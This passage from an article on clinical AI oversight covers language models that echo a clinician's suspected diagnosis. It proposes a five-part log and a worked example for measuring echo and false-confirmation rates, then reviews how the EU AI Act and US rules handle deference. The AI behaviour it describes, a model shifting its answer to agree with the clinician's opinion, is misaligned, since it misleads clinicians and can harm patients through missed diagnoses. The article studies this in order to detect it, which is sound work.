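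The results don't show how the model behaved in the visits where the error remained. It may have warned the clinician, who ignored the warning. It may have missed the right diagnosis regardless of what she entered, or it may have missed it only because her diagnosis was in the record. To find out, researchers could take the visits that the physicians rated as wrong, delete the diagnosis and any treatment that reveals it, and have the model diagnose the patient. If the model often named the right condition, the clinician's entry had probably kept it from doing so during the visit.

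The ratings could also miss errors because the physicians judged the visits from the clinical record, which the model had read too. If a clinician never asked whether the pain spread to the patient's back, or asked and didn't write it down, the record would support her diagnosis, and both the model and the rater might accept it.

### What a hospital would have to log

None of the three projects recorded everything needed to detect a loop in which clinician and AI defer to each other. ScreenTrustCAD came closest. It recorded the radiologists' unaided readings, the AI's reading and the final decision, but its AI saw only the image, so it had no second answer that the radiologists' opinions could have influenced. In MASAI, the radiologists saw the AI's score from the start, so they gave no unaided first answer. AI Consult reviewed the clinician's entries, including the clinician's opinion, but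 didn't give a matching verdict with that opinion left out.

A hospital using a language model needs to record five things for each case: the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer without seeing the clinician's, the AI's answer after seeing it, the clinician's final decision and the confirmed diagnosis. The table shows hypothetical combinations for patients whose doctor first suspects an embolism.

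| AI without her answer | AI with her answer | Her final decision | Confirmed diagnosis | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissection | Embolism | Embolism | Dissection | False confirmation, probably from echoing |
| Embolism | Embolism | Embolism | Dissection | False confirmation from a shared mistake |
| Dissection | Dissection | Dissection | Dissection | The AI corrected her |
| Dissection | Embolism | Embolism | Embolism | The echo supported a correct diagnosis |

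With only the last three entries, the first two patients would look identical.

The echo rate comes from comparing each of the AI's two answers with the clinician's first answer. The false confirmation rate is the share of cases in which the clinician's first answer was wrong, the AI that had seen it agreed, and the clinician kept it.

Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 cases, and the clinicians' first answers are right in 800 and wrong in 200. Before seeing these answers, the AI agrees with 640 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, or 67% of all cases. After seeing them, it agrees with 720 of the right ones and 110 of the wrong ones, or 83%. The echo rate is the difference, 16 percentage points. Among the wrong answers alone, agreement rises from 15% to 55%, an echo rate of 40 points, so the hospital should calculate the rate separately for right and wrong answers. If clinicians keep 100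 of the 110 wrong answers that the AI agreed with after seeing them, the rate of false confirmation is 10% of all cases, or half of the initial mistakes.

The log also shows which mistakes were shared and which were echoes. If the AI working alone had given the same wrong answer in 25 of those 100 cases, echoing may have done harm in the other 75. Some of the clinicians in those 75 cases would have kept their diagnosis whatever the AI told them, and only a randomised experiment could show how many.

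The hospital should run each version of the input several times, or it will mistake some random changes in the AI's answers for echoes of the clinician's opinion. It should save the exact input and the model version, since the model may behave differently after an update. It also has to remove the clinician's opinion from the notes and orders, as well as from the prompt.

The confirmed diagnosis is the hardest entry to get. Hospitals tend to investigate when people disagree, as the screening panels did, and to stop when they agree, so the cases most likely to contain a false confirmation are the least likely to have a reliable diagnosis. A hospital that calculated its rates only from patients who had further tests would probably miss many false confirmations. It would do better to check for later admissions, test results and deaths in a random sample of all cases, including those in which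 everyone agreed.

A hospital also faces an ethical problem if it runs the AI both with and without the doctor's opinion while the patient is still in the building. If the AI names an embolism with her opinion and a dissection without it, and she sees only the first answer, the log contains a warning she hasn't seen. Running the AI without her opinion weeks later would avoid knowingly withholding a warning, but would be too late to help those patients. It may be better to show her both answers whenever they differ. She would then see how her opinion had changed the AI's answer, though the hospital could no longer use those cases to measure what happens when clinicians see only the answer influenced by their opinion.

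### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic software that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device. Its obligations for such devices do not apply before August 2027. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

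Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers clinicians deferring to AI, but not AI systems adjusting their output to match the opinion of the person overseeing them. A doctor could meet all the article's conditions and override the model whenever she disagreed with it, yet still be misled when it agreed with her. It requires two people to verify some results separately, but only when a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces.

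Two other articles are more relevant. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, which it calls "feedback loops". This could apply to a model that retrains on diagnoses clinicians accepted from it, but not to a model that repeats a doctor's suspicion within one conversation. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. A hospital could use this capability to build the five-part log, but the article doesn't require anyone to record the clinician's first answer or to run the model without it.

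In the United States, regulation depends first on whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided that it doesn't analyse medical images and that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. Mammography AI therefore still counts as a device, while a language model that comments on written notes may be exempt. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

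The American test also addresses deference in only one direction, by checking whether the clinician can judge the software's reasoning independently. Neither the law nor the guidance calls on developers to measure how the output changes when the input includes the clinician's opinion. A model that echoes the clinician could pass quite easily, because a doctor will have little trouble following the reasons for a diagnosis she suggested herself.
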